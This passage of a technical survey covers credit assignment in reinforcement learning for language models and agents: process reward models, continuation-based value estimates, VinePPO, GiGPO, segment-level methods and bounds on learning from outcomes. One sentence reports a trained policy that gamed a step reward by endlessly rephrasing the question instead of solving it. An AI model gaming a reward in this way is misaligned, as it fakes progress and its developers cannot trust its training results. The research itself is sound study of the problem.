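The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ only slightly in picking solutions, and none of these PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2 percent. The gaps in finding errors are large, and the PRM trained on human labels did best with the least data.

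Both kinds of mislabelling appear in the detailed results. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the team's completions accepted only 54 percent of fully correct solutions, while the one trained on a judge's labels for the same data accepted 95 percent. One would expect this if sound steps on hard problems had been labelled incorrect because the finisher failed. The opposite mislabelling appears in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's completions located the wrong step in 3.8 percent of these solutions, while one trained on human labels located it in 38.2 percent.

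In difficult training problems, steps are often correct even though the model appears to have no chance of success from them. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each, and had the model compare its failed attempts with reference solutions to find the first mistake. The model succeeded 0.0726 percent of the time when it continued from just before that mistake and 0.0713 percent when it continued from just after. With eight completions per prefix, fewer than one in a hundred correct prefixes would lead to any success, so they could hardly ever be distinguished from prefixes containing the mistake. When the model replaced the mistaken step with a correction, which it wrote using the reference solution, its success rate rose to 1.56 percent. Some of the "correct" prefixes may contain errors, because the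 model located the mistakes itself.

Zhang and colleagues got their best results from the most lenient rule, under which one success in eight is enough. Requiring more successes worsened results on both tests. Under the lenient rule, the label depends less on the chance of success and more on whether the solution can still be completed, which is close to the second part of Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake. Results improved further when Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the completions and a judge model agreed about where the first error was. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained with this filter scored 67.6 percent on picking solutions and 73.5 on finding errors.

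The finishing model's influence on a step's score is noise if the target is correctness, which is how Zhang and colleagues treat it, but for credit assignment it is part of the quantity being estimated. The fraction of completions that succeed is an unbiased estimate of V for the finishing model, so the only difficulty is that this model may not be the policy in training. Their study doesn't settle which labels train a policy best. They tested choosing among answers and finding errors, and they list the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning as unexplored.

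### Progress: measuring against a second policy

Rewarding each step by its chance of success encourages the policy to produce steps like step 1. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong model's chance of succeeding from it, the trained policy only rephrased the question and never solved it, because each rephrasing kept the score high. A progress score gives no reward for rephrasing, since the chance of success stays the same.

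Ranking steps by chance of success alone also causes problems in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, extends each with several candidate steps and retains the best. The search can keep a step that lowered a good prefix's chance of success by 0.05 and drop one that raised a poorer prefix's chance by 0.20. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by Q^π + αA^μ, the same sum they use as the multiplier in training. It adds weighted progress under the prover to the policy's own chance of success.

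The policy's own advantages repeat the outcome update, and they are close to zero when the policy almost always fails, as it does on the 334 olympiad problems. The prover therefore has to be a different policy. Setlur and colleagues usually use a best-of-K policy, which writes K solutions and submits a correct one if there is one. If the original policy succeeds with probability p from a given prefix, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much the prover's success probability differs between a good step and a bad one.

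| Policy's chance after the good and the bad step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the policy does fairly well, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds after either step, so the difference between the steps disappears. If the policy nearly always fails, a prover that gets only a few attempts is too weak, but one that gets 32 is useful. If the policy never succeeds, the difference is zero however many attempts the prover gets.

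Setlur and colleagues also give a theorem for choosing provers. It puts a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the policy's steps, and falls when they conflict with the policy's own advantages. However, the proof in their appendix reverses a sign partway through. Applying the performance difference lemma directly to their update, with α = 1, gives an improvement proportional to

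E[(A^π)²] + E[A^π A^μ]

when the learning rate is small. Variation in the prover's advantages therefore helps a single update only where it lines up with the policy's own advantages. A prover might still help over many updates, by leading the policy to prefixes from which it can succeed, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The case for provers rests on experiments.

In a toy task, the policy had to produce a hidden five-token sequence. It reached full accuracy within 350 updates when trained on the combined reward, but made little progress with the outcome reward alone. Only provers of moderate strength helped the policy learn.

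The main experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on competition mathematics. To train the verifiers that predict progress, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prefixes for each policy and estimated the chance of success at each from 20 completions. Search with the combined score was more than 8 percent more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model. It also used 1.5 to 5 times less computation according to the abstract, or 5 to 10 times less according to a later section. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

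Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in reinforcement learning had gained only 1 or 2 percent over outcome rewards. With progress rewards, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models finished more than 7 percent ahead of the same models trained on outcome rewards, and learned five to six times faster. The 2-billion model was the better prover for both policies, even though they overtook it within a few updates. The progress reward had a large weight, α = 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger, so it often outweighed the outcome reward.

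Progress rewards also kept the solutions more varied. With up to 128 attempts at a problem, the 2-billion-parameter model found a correct solution more than 7 percent more often after training with progress rewards than after outcome training. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model it came from.

The sixfold speed-up counts only samples drawn during reinforcement learning. Training the verifier took another 6 million completions, 20 for each of 300,000 prefixes, while the 2-billion-parameter model's whole reinforcement learning run used 320,000 solutions (10,000 updates on batches of 32). A developer who can reuse the verifier across many runs might make up for the extra samples, but a single run needs far more samples than the sixfold figure implies.

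### Where progress rewards fail

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested progress rewards independently, writing their own code because no official code was available. They used a task that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. A prover that also never succeeded gave no signal, as the best-of-K formula predicts.

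Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two better provers, which solved about 65 and 85 percent of the graphs. These gave non-zero progress scores to about 50 and 60 percent of steps, but the policy still solved no graphs, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters. They think the provers were too unlike the policy. The corrected formula above is consistent with this, since a policy that never succeeds has advantages of zero, and no prover's advantages can align with those. One small model on one artificial task is limited evidence, and other settings might have worked.

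On smaller graphs, which the model solved about 20 percent of the time at the start, progress rewards and outcome rewards both succeeded. With outcome rewards, the model also learned to solve the hard graphs once Prakash and Buvanesh added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training set. Adding graphs with fewer branches or shorter paths did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on those graphs.

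Jia and colleagues question the need for step labels on theoretical grounds. They fit step rewards to the observed outcomes by least squares, then train on the fitted rewards as if they were real labels. The error in a policy's estimated reward grows at most as the number of steps to the power 3/2, divided by the square root of the number of solutions. The data needed therefore grow at most with the cube of the solution length, rather than exponentially, provided the data cover the steps that the new policy will write. They conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms. But a cubic bound still allows step labels to save a lot of data on long solutions.

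For agents, *RLVP* (2026) proposes running the untrained policy several times on each task before using progress rewards, to check whether the progress signal differs between attempts. If it does not, the outcome reward alone is better. *RLVP* also argues that automatic checkers work best for detecting bad moves, such as breaking an operating rule, and worst for certifying progress. A penalty for breaking a rule is a correctness score, and it doesn't require estimating how the task will end.

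## Estimating credit forward, from an unfinished solution

The value of a prefix is the average reward over everything the policy might write next, so it can be estimated by random sampling, known as Monte Carlo estimation. The policy finishes the solution from that point K times, and the estimate is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. On average, this equals the true value, however small K is. A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. Forward estimation therefore bases a step's credit on what tends to follow it, regardless of how the original solution ended.

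A single estimate can be far off. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true value V, is √(V(1 − V)/K). The table gives this error for V = 0.5.

| Continuations (K) | Standard error of one value | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A step's credit is the difference between two independent value estimates, so its variance is double that of either estimate and its standard error is √2 times as large. Most steps also change the value only a little. Measuring a change of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 continuations from each end of the step.

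A small K is usable for two reasons. The error shrinks as the value approaches 0 or 1. With nine continuations, it is 0.17 at a value of 0.5 but 0.07 at 0.95. Training also averages over many steps and rollouts, so independent errors largely cancel.

### Continuations as labels for a process reward model

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human step labels used for earlier PRMs with labels computed from continuations. A separate model, the completer, finishes each solution N times from the end of every step. The soft label for a step is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. With N = 8, a 7-billion-parameter completer labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

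To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched 86 percent of their marks at N = 4 but matched fewer as N grew, because more completions give a wrong step more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The wrong count in the previous section would pass as correct 59 percent of the time with four completions and 83 percent with eight. Soft labels moved closer to the human marks as N grew. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels because they fitted a standard training pipeline.

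The team then trained policies with PPO, using the PRM's score as a reward after each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. With a reward model trained on outcomes instead, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

This training also made the PRM out of date. Before it, choosing among 256 solutions by PRM score solved 37.3 percent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1 percent for majority voting. Afterwards, choosing by PRM score solved 41.1 percent, below the 42.3 percent for majority voting. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

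Labelling every step also takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error in a wrong solution. It samples k completions from the midpoint. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. In the paper's example, completions succeed a quarter of the time after step 4, half the time after step 6 and never after step 7, so the search identifies step 7 as the first error. For a solution in 16 pieces with k = 8, this takes about 32 completions, compared with 128 to label every piece.

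The search assumes that an error removes all chance of success and that no later step restores it. In the previous section's five-step solution, step 3 repairs the wrong count in step 2. The estimated chance of success after step 3 is 0.9, so the search moves on to later steps and marks step 4, the wrong average, as the error. This misses an error if the PRM is meant to measure correctness, but it is a good result for credit assignment because the solution lost its remaining chance of success at step 4.

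OmegaPRM also keeps its completions. When a prefix leads to both right and wrong answers, each wrong completion becomes a new solution to search. The method favours wrong completions whose prefixes usually lead to right answers, since the policy should have avoided those mistakes. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by checking every step. Binary search accounts for a factor of about four in that 75-fold gain, so most of it must come from reusing completions. Labels from one tree share a problem and prefixes, which makes them less informative than the same number of labels from separate solutions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) saves further checks by choosing where to start the search based on the problem's difficulty.

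On a small test set of step labels, a PRM trained on soft labels was right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for one trained on hard labels. This difference was clearer than the one *Math-Shepherd* found. The abstract reports that Gemini Pro improved from 51 to 69.4 percent on MATH problems, but plain majority voting over 64 solutions already gave 67.2 percent, so the PRM added 2.2 points.

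### VinePPO: fresh continuations during training

Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM sample continuations once, before training, and rely on a PRM to generalise from them. *VinePPO* (2024) describes a version of PPO that samples continuations from the current policy throughout training, so its value estimates don't go out of date and it doesn't need a critic to predict them.

In each round, the policy generates eight solutions to each problem. The algorithm splits each solution into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. It then samples K = 9 continuations of each prefix from the policy and uses their average reward as the value of that prefix. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it, and the usual PPO update follows. The policy does not train on the continuations. Because the algorithm samples them separately from the step it evaluates,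 the expected update is correct even with K = 1.

The experiments used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each first fine-tuned on the training problems. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO, a choice that if anything favours PPO. Both methods trained on 64 solutions per problem.

| Model and test | PPO (%) | VinePPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 50.1 | 53.4 |
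| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The gains are larger on the harder problems. VinePPO also beat GRPO on both models and datasets.

VinePPO's training steps were slower than PPO's, averaging 380 seconds instead of 80 on MATH for the small model and 583 instead of 312 for the large one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in 9 times fewer steps for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one. *VinePPO* reports that this made it 3.0 and 1.51 times faster, respectively. The average step times agree with the second figure but imply a speedup closer to 1.9 times for the small model. Raising K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and shortened training overall. These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the compute needed for continuations rises steeply with length, as the next section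 shows.

The researchers then tested the critic directly. They estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 continuations, which leaves a standard error of at most 0.03. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, they sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance. VinePPO's nine-sample estimates picked the best step far more often.

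This critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the true values. But a critic can do that by recognising which problems are easy and which are hard, without distinguishing between steps within a problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. The researchers suspect that it memorised openings, which resemble one another, and failed to generalise to the more varied text that follows.

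VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 percent of the time, while the critic's share started low and rose to 65 percent. Nine continuations can't give an estimate that close to a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, where sampling noise is small, which probably explains why so few continuations were enough. Nine would give noisier estimates on tasks where success stays uncertain for longer.

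### Trading noise for bias

A critic lets the algorithm skip the continuations by substituting a predicted value for the unfinished part of a rollout. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping. PPO usually controls how much it bootstraps with a number λ between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here V̂ is the critic's prediction, except at the end of the solution, where it is the actual reward R. With λ = 0, a step's credit is the change in predicted value at that step alone. With λ = 1, all later changes also count in full, and the sum telescopes to R − V̂(sₜ).

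In the four-step wrong solution from earlier, the values were 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. Step 2, the correct count, has a true advantage of +0.3. With an accurate critic, its estimated advantage is +0.3 at λ = 0, −0.1 at λ = 0.5 and −0.6 at λ = 1, because a larger λ gives more weight to the later mistake. This noise from later steps averages out over many rollouts.

With λ = 0, a wrong prediction by the critic moves credit between neighbouring steps, as an earlier example showed, and more data from the policy won't average the error out unless the critic itself improves. The same error causes no bias when λ = 1. Lowering λ therefore reduces noise but adds bias.

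PPO worked best with λ = 1 in the *VinePPO* experiments, as expected when the critic ranks steps so badly. With that setting, PPO trained on R − V̂(sₜ), which includes the noise from all later steps, while VinePPO used only the change in value at each step. *VinePPO* attributes the method's whole gain over PPO to better value estimates, but some of it probably comes from leaving out that noise. The two effects are hard to separate because accurate value estimates make it safe to leave the noise out.

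### Going back to a point and starting again

All these methods restart the policy from a chosen point. This is easy with text because the state is just the prompt and the prefix, which any inference program can feed back to the model, though a later section shows that even this can introduce small errors.

An agent's history is only part of its state. Zhang distinguishes between feeding the text back, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment. Feeding back the history of a software task does not restore the files, installed packages and running processes as they were at turn 30. Developers can save snapshots of a sandbox, as Liu and colleagues did to resume attempts at software tasks, but each snapshot takes storage and time. Actions taken with live tools may be impossible to undo. If an agent has sent an email or placed an order, every later continuation starts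 after that action.

If the environment can be restored exactly, comparing the outcomes of two actions from the same point gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. Zhang proves that without restoration, the history, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

The number of continuations is a further obstacle. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers N attempts of T turns each, with N − 1 extra continuations at every turn, and estimates that this takes on the order of N²T continuations. Eight attempts of 50 turns would need 2,800 extra continuations for one task.

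### GiGPO: attempts that pass through the same state

Agents often return to earlier states of the environment, and several attempts at one task tend to reach the same states. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated states instead of restarts. Its method, GiGPO, runs several attempts from the same starting state, then groups all the actions taken from the same state. An action's return is the final reward, discounted by the number of turns between the action and the reward. Its step advantage is that return minus the average return of the actions in its group, sometimes divided by the standard deviation of those returns. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole attempt.

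Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. One attempt opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another clicks "next page" and eventually fails. All three clicks started from the same results page. With a discount factor of 0.95, their returns are about 0.86, 0.95 and 0, so their step advantages are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. These advantages rank the clicks correctly, whereas GRPO would give the first two equal credit. But the click on the wrong product still earns positive credit, because the attempt went on to buy the right one.

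The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks lasting up to 50 turns, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three runs. The GiGPO results are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
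| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The comparisons added 0.54 seconds to training iterations of about 363 seconds, or 0.15 percent. (The paper's own figure, under 0.002 percent, does not match these timings.)

In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, an independent team (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the released code with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and got similar gains. On ALFWorld, GRPO scored 66.3 percent and GiGPO scored 86.3 percent. On WebShop, GRPO scored 59.1 percent and GiGPO scored 66.1 percent.

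GiGPO's step term depends on states recurring within a group of attempts. In ALFWorld, more than 65 percent of the distinct states in a group occurred at least twice. The step term is zero for a state that occurs only once, and if no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. GiGPO also has no differences in return to compare when every attempt in a group fails, because all the returns are zero. Fan and colleagues found that every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups in the first ALFWorld iteration and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

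Even identical states may not be fully comparable. GiGPO groups an attempt that reaches a room at turn 45 of 50 with one that gets there at turn 5, although the attempt with fewer turns left is less likely to finish.

### Joining the attempts into a graph

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a method named GraphGPO. It found that early in ALFWorld training, about 22 percent of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while about 65 percent of those in successful attempts did not. GraphGPO merges all the attempts into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows, and scores an action by how close the resulting state is to the goal along the shortest known path. A good step in a failed attempt can then earn credit if another attempt reached the goal from that state. In the shop, the right product is one click from success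 and the wrong one is three clicks away, so opening the wrong product now scores well below opening the right one.

The shortest path is an optimistic measure, because a state from which one attempt in eight happened to reach the goal scores the same as one from which all eight reached it equally fast. GraphGPO's credits therefore do not estimate changes in V. In the reruns by Fan and colleagues, GraphGPO scored 88.6 percent on ALFWorld, where its difference from GiGPO was too small to mean much with 420 test episodes. On WebShop it scored 73.8 percent, well ahead of GiGPO.

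GRAFT, a method by Yao and colleagues, builds a similar graph but uses it to estimate values. Each state's value is the average value of the states that followed it, and the credit for an action is the change in value. In the shop, opening the right product leads to success, clicking "next page" leads to failure, and the detour leads back to the results page. Ignoring discounting, the value of the results page is V = (1 + 0 + V)/3, which gives V = 0.5. Opening the right product therefore earns +0.5, clicking "next page" earns −0.5, and the detour earns 0.

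This is also bootstrapping, but the value estimates come from a graph instead of a critic. Yao and colleagues prove that their credit has no more error than GiGPO's or GRPO's, but the proof uses the true values, and a graph built from eight attempts gives only rough estimates. So they also blend in the value changes at later steps, much as PPO does with λ.

All these methods need a rule for when two states count as the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out for GiGPO. Exact matching works for simulated rooms and shop pages, but it fails for written reasoning, where a prefix recurs only if two solutions begin with the same words, and for agents whose states include long logs. *TIGPO* (2026) finds more matches by keeping the graph from one policy update to the next. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement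 Learning* (2026) groups steps by what the agent observes, and GRAFT can merge texts whose numerical representations are similar enough. Looser matching gives more comparisons but can merge states that only look alike. For example, two copies of a program can print the same test failure but contain different bugs, so an edit that fixes one may not fix the other.

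## How fine the unit of credit should be, and what it costs

An algorithm can give separate credit to each token, segment of consecutive tokens, reasoning step, agent turn or whole rollout. Smaller units locate good and bad decisions more precisely. In the earlier example where the model miscounted the multiples of 7 and then corrected the count, a segment containing both steps would get +0.4, so training would make both the miscount and the correction more likely.

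| Unit | What its credit can single out | What sets the boundaries | Extra tokens in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout | A better or worse attempt | The prompt and the final answer | 0 |
| Turn | One command, with the reasoning before it | The environment's response | Not applicable |
| Segment | A stretch of text, sometimes cut mid-sentence | A token count, or the policy's uncertainty | 1.44 million (5 per solution) |
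| Step | One line or claim | Line breaks, punctuation or an annotator | 5.76 million (20 per solution) |
| Token | One word or piece of a word | The model's vocabulary | 1.15 billion |

### What forward estimates cost

The last column is for 16 solutions of 4,000 tokens each, which take 64,000 tokens to generate. Suppose the algorithm estimates one value per unit from nine continuations. These average 2,000 tokens, because their starting points lie evenly along the solution. Scoring five segments per solution then takes 16 × 5 × 9 × 2,000 = 1.44 million tokens. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the value of a finished solution is already known.)

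Splitting a solution into n units and sampling K continuations for each requires about nK/2 extra tokens for every token in the original solution. With K = 9, that is 22.5 extra tokens for five segments, 90 for twenty steps, and 18,000 when each token of a 4,000-token solution is its own unit.

If steps stay the same size, doubling a solution's length doubles both the number of steps and the length of each continuation used to score them. Scoring the solution therefore takes four times as many tokens, while generating it takes only twice as many. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 200-token steps, generating 16 solutions of that length would take 368,000 tokens, and scoring them would take about 190 million.

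Finer units are also harder to measure, because a shorter unit usually changes the value less while the sampling error stays about the same.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, take even more compute. A unit's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the units could be added. Suppose the policy solves the problem about multiples of 7 half the time without help, 90 percent of the time if given the correct count, 80 percent if given the correct average, and always if given both. A solution that states the count first and then the average gets forward credits of +0.4 for the count and +0.1 for the average. The Shapley values are +0.3 for the count (the mean of 0.4 and 0.2) and +0.2 for the average (the mean of 0.3 and 0.1).

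Both divisions add up to 0.5. If each step is credited only with its own number, the first division is the right one for the policy gradient, because the policy already had the count when it wrote the average.

Forward estimates need one value per prefix, whereas exact Shapley values need one for every subset of the units. Five segments have 32 subsets, twenty steps have about a million, and 4,000 tokens have a number of subsets more than 1,200 digits long. SCAR, a 2025 method that uses Shapley values to spread a reward over tokens or longer spans, therefore approximates those values.

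### Cutting where the policy is unsure

Many tokens need no separate estimate, because the policy was almost certain to write them. If a token has probability p, its advantage is (1 − p) times the difference between its own Q and the average Q of the alternatives. With a reward of 0 or 1, a token with probability 0.98 can therefore change the chance of success by at most 0.02. A token the policy was unsure about can also have no effect, as when the policy is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and either word leads to the same chance of success.

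Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, use token probabilities to decide where to divide a solution into segments. Their method for short solutions, SPO-chain, marks every token whose probability was below a threshold and ends a segment after every five marked tokens. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and credits the segment with the change in value. Only the marked tokens receive that credit, because a mask removes the others from the policy-gradient term.

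The experiments on GSM8K used RhoMath 1.1B, the smaller model from the *VinePPO* experiments. This table gives test accuracy in percent with and without the mask:

| Unit of credit | All tokens | Only low-probability tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| Segment (SPO-chain) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The full method beats GRPO by 11 points, but adding only the mask to GRPO gains 7.9 points without any continuations. When both methods use the mask, segments add the other 3.1 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and may also reduce overfitting.

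Making segments very short helped only a little. Segments with two uncertain tokens did slightly better than segments with five, while segments with a hundred did much worse. Cutting at uncertain tokens also worked better than cutting at line breaks or at fixed lengths, even though it used the fewest samples. SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text.

For long solutions, Guo and colleagues also train on the continuations they sample to estimate values. Their method, SPO-tree, samples six opening segments from the prompt, six second segments from each opening, and six completions from each second segment, which gives 216 full solutions with shared openings. A segment's value is the average reward of the completions below it in the tree. Its credit is that value minus the average value of its siblings, the segments that continue the same prefix. The siblings'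 average estimates the value of the prefix, so the credit estimates an advantage. The policy trains on every segment with non-zero credit.

They tested SPO-tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. These are its scores on 500 competition problems:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
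| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers. The training mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is valuable but is weaker evidence of whether it could solve harder problems.

### Turns, and a few chosen decisions

For agents, each response from the environment marks a natural boundary between units of credit. Turn-PPO, a 2025 variant of PPO, treats each turn as one action and estimates advantages per turn instead of per token. The critic then has far fewer values to predict, but all the tokens in a turn share the same credit, so a bad command also penalises any sound reasoning before it in the turn.

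Estimating turn values without a critic requires comparable attempts. GiGPO compares actions taken from identical states, which rarely recur when an agent works in a shell, the text interface through which programmers run commands. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, compare commands by their grammar instead. They parse each command into a syntax tree, turn the tree into a list of symbols and count how many edits would change one list into another. Their method, A³, then adds up three signals for each turn:

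- whether the attempt scored above the median for its task;
- how its final reward compares with the average for other attempts that issued similar commands at the same turn;
- how attempts that took the same branch fared, compared with all attempts that had a similar history up to that point.

The second signal's baseline depends on the action, which the ordinary policy gradient does not allow. If a command always leads to success, every attempt in its group has the same reward, so the command gets no credit from this signal. The third signal does credit the choice of command, because it compares one branch with the average over all branches.

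Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B with four attempts per task, each with at most six turns. On ShellOps, their own set of file tasks, A³ gave exact answers on 46.5 percent of text questions, compared with 25.5 percent for the next-best reinforcement learning method. On tasks that combined an answer with file edits, it scored 21.9 percent against 11.3. Computing the credit took 0.023 seconds per training step, compared with 0.37 for a version of GiGPO that matches sequences and 31.8 for one that uses a language model to match states.

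A³ did not keep its lead on ShellOps-Pro, a harder set with larger workspaces. With limits of six, eight and ten turns, it scored 22.9, 25.9 and 25.3 percent, compared with GiGPO's 27.1, 26.3 and 25.7. It moved ahead only when a separate tool selected relevant files for the model before it started, scoring between 29.9 and 31.1 percent.

The method is also sensitive to how many consecutive commands it compares. The average score on text questions was 44.5 percent when it compared up to three, but 29.8 percent when it compared up to two. Dropping the second and third signals gave 39.0 percent, so turn credit with the two-command limit did worse than no turn credit.

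Some methods put most of the update on a few decisions. HICRA, from 2025, gives extra weight to tokens that plan a solution, such as a phrase that marks a change of strategy. CARL, from the same year, trains an agent only on actions that look critical, judged by the policy's uncertainty. Neither planning language nor uncertainty measures a change in value, so both methods depend on how well these signs predict which decisions mattered.

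Concentrating credit on particular turns does not always improve training. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained a multi-turn agent with a graded reward, which gives partial credit, and varied how the reward was spread over turns. Giving every turn the same credit raised the average task score from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating credit on particular turns lowered it to 0.510, and shuffling that credit among turns gave almost the same score, 0.513, so the targeting did no better than chance. A right-or-wrong reward did worst, at about 0.484. Most of the graded reward's benefit came from groups in which every attempt failed, because partial credit still separated better attempts from worse ones. Three reward levels kept 96 percent of that benefit.

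The mask in SPO-chain is a safer way to concentrate updates than dropping or boosting whole turns, because the tokens it drops can have only small advantages, whereas methods that work on whole turns could miss large ones.

### What outcomes alone can reveal

Finer feedback would be essential if outcomes could not, even with a lot of data, show which behaviour is better. The cubic bound of Jia and colleagues on the data needed implies that they can, under certain conditions. It comes from their Theorem 1, in which a learner fits one of M candidate reward functions to the outcomes of n solutions of H steps each. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's error in the expected reward of a new policy is at most a constant times

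H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

The theorem assumes the true reward function is among the candidates. The coverage factor C is based on how often the new policy reaches each state-action pair, divided by how often the policy that generated the data reached it. C is the largest such ratio over all pairs.

In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the data may cover every position without covering every sequence. In text, the state contains everything written so far, so only one sequence leads to it. The ratio for the last step is therefore the ratio for the whole solution, which is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely to write each of 100 steps in some solution, C is at least 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The bound is polynomial in H if C is held fixed, but C can grow exponentially with H.

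This weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that learning from outcomes must fail. Standard guarantees for step labels depend on the same ratio, so they weaken too. Online training keeps the ratio smaller by collecting new solutions after each update. The theorem is also limited because it bounds only the error in the total reward, which can be divided among the steps in many ways.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a bound in the opposite direction. Suppose a good and a bad version of step t lead to different distributions of states, and Δ² measures that difference. Telling the two versions apart from final outcomes, with a total error rate of at most ε, then takes at least

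n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

samples when the remaining signal is weak. Here H − t is the number of steps still to come, and η is the largest share of the difference that can survive one step. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes can reveal the effect of steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, they reach back only 32 steps. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps when η = 0.9.

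The proof depends on three assumptions. First, each prefix can be summarised by its content, such as the claims established so far, and the next summary depends only on the current one. Second, different summaries lead to overlapping next summaries at every step, so η is below 1. Third, the test uses only final outcomes, which depend only on the last summary.

The first two assumptions are in tension for text. Adding a step to a prefix erases nothing, so the raw text has η = 1, and the signal fades only if the summary discards details. Emadi points out that one can always add detail to the summary until the first assumption holds, but more detail means less overlap, which moves η back towards 1 and weakens the bound.

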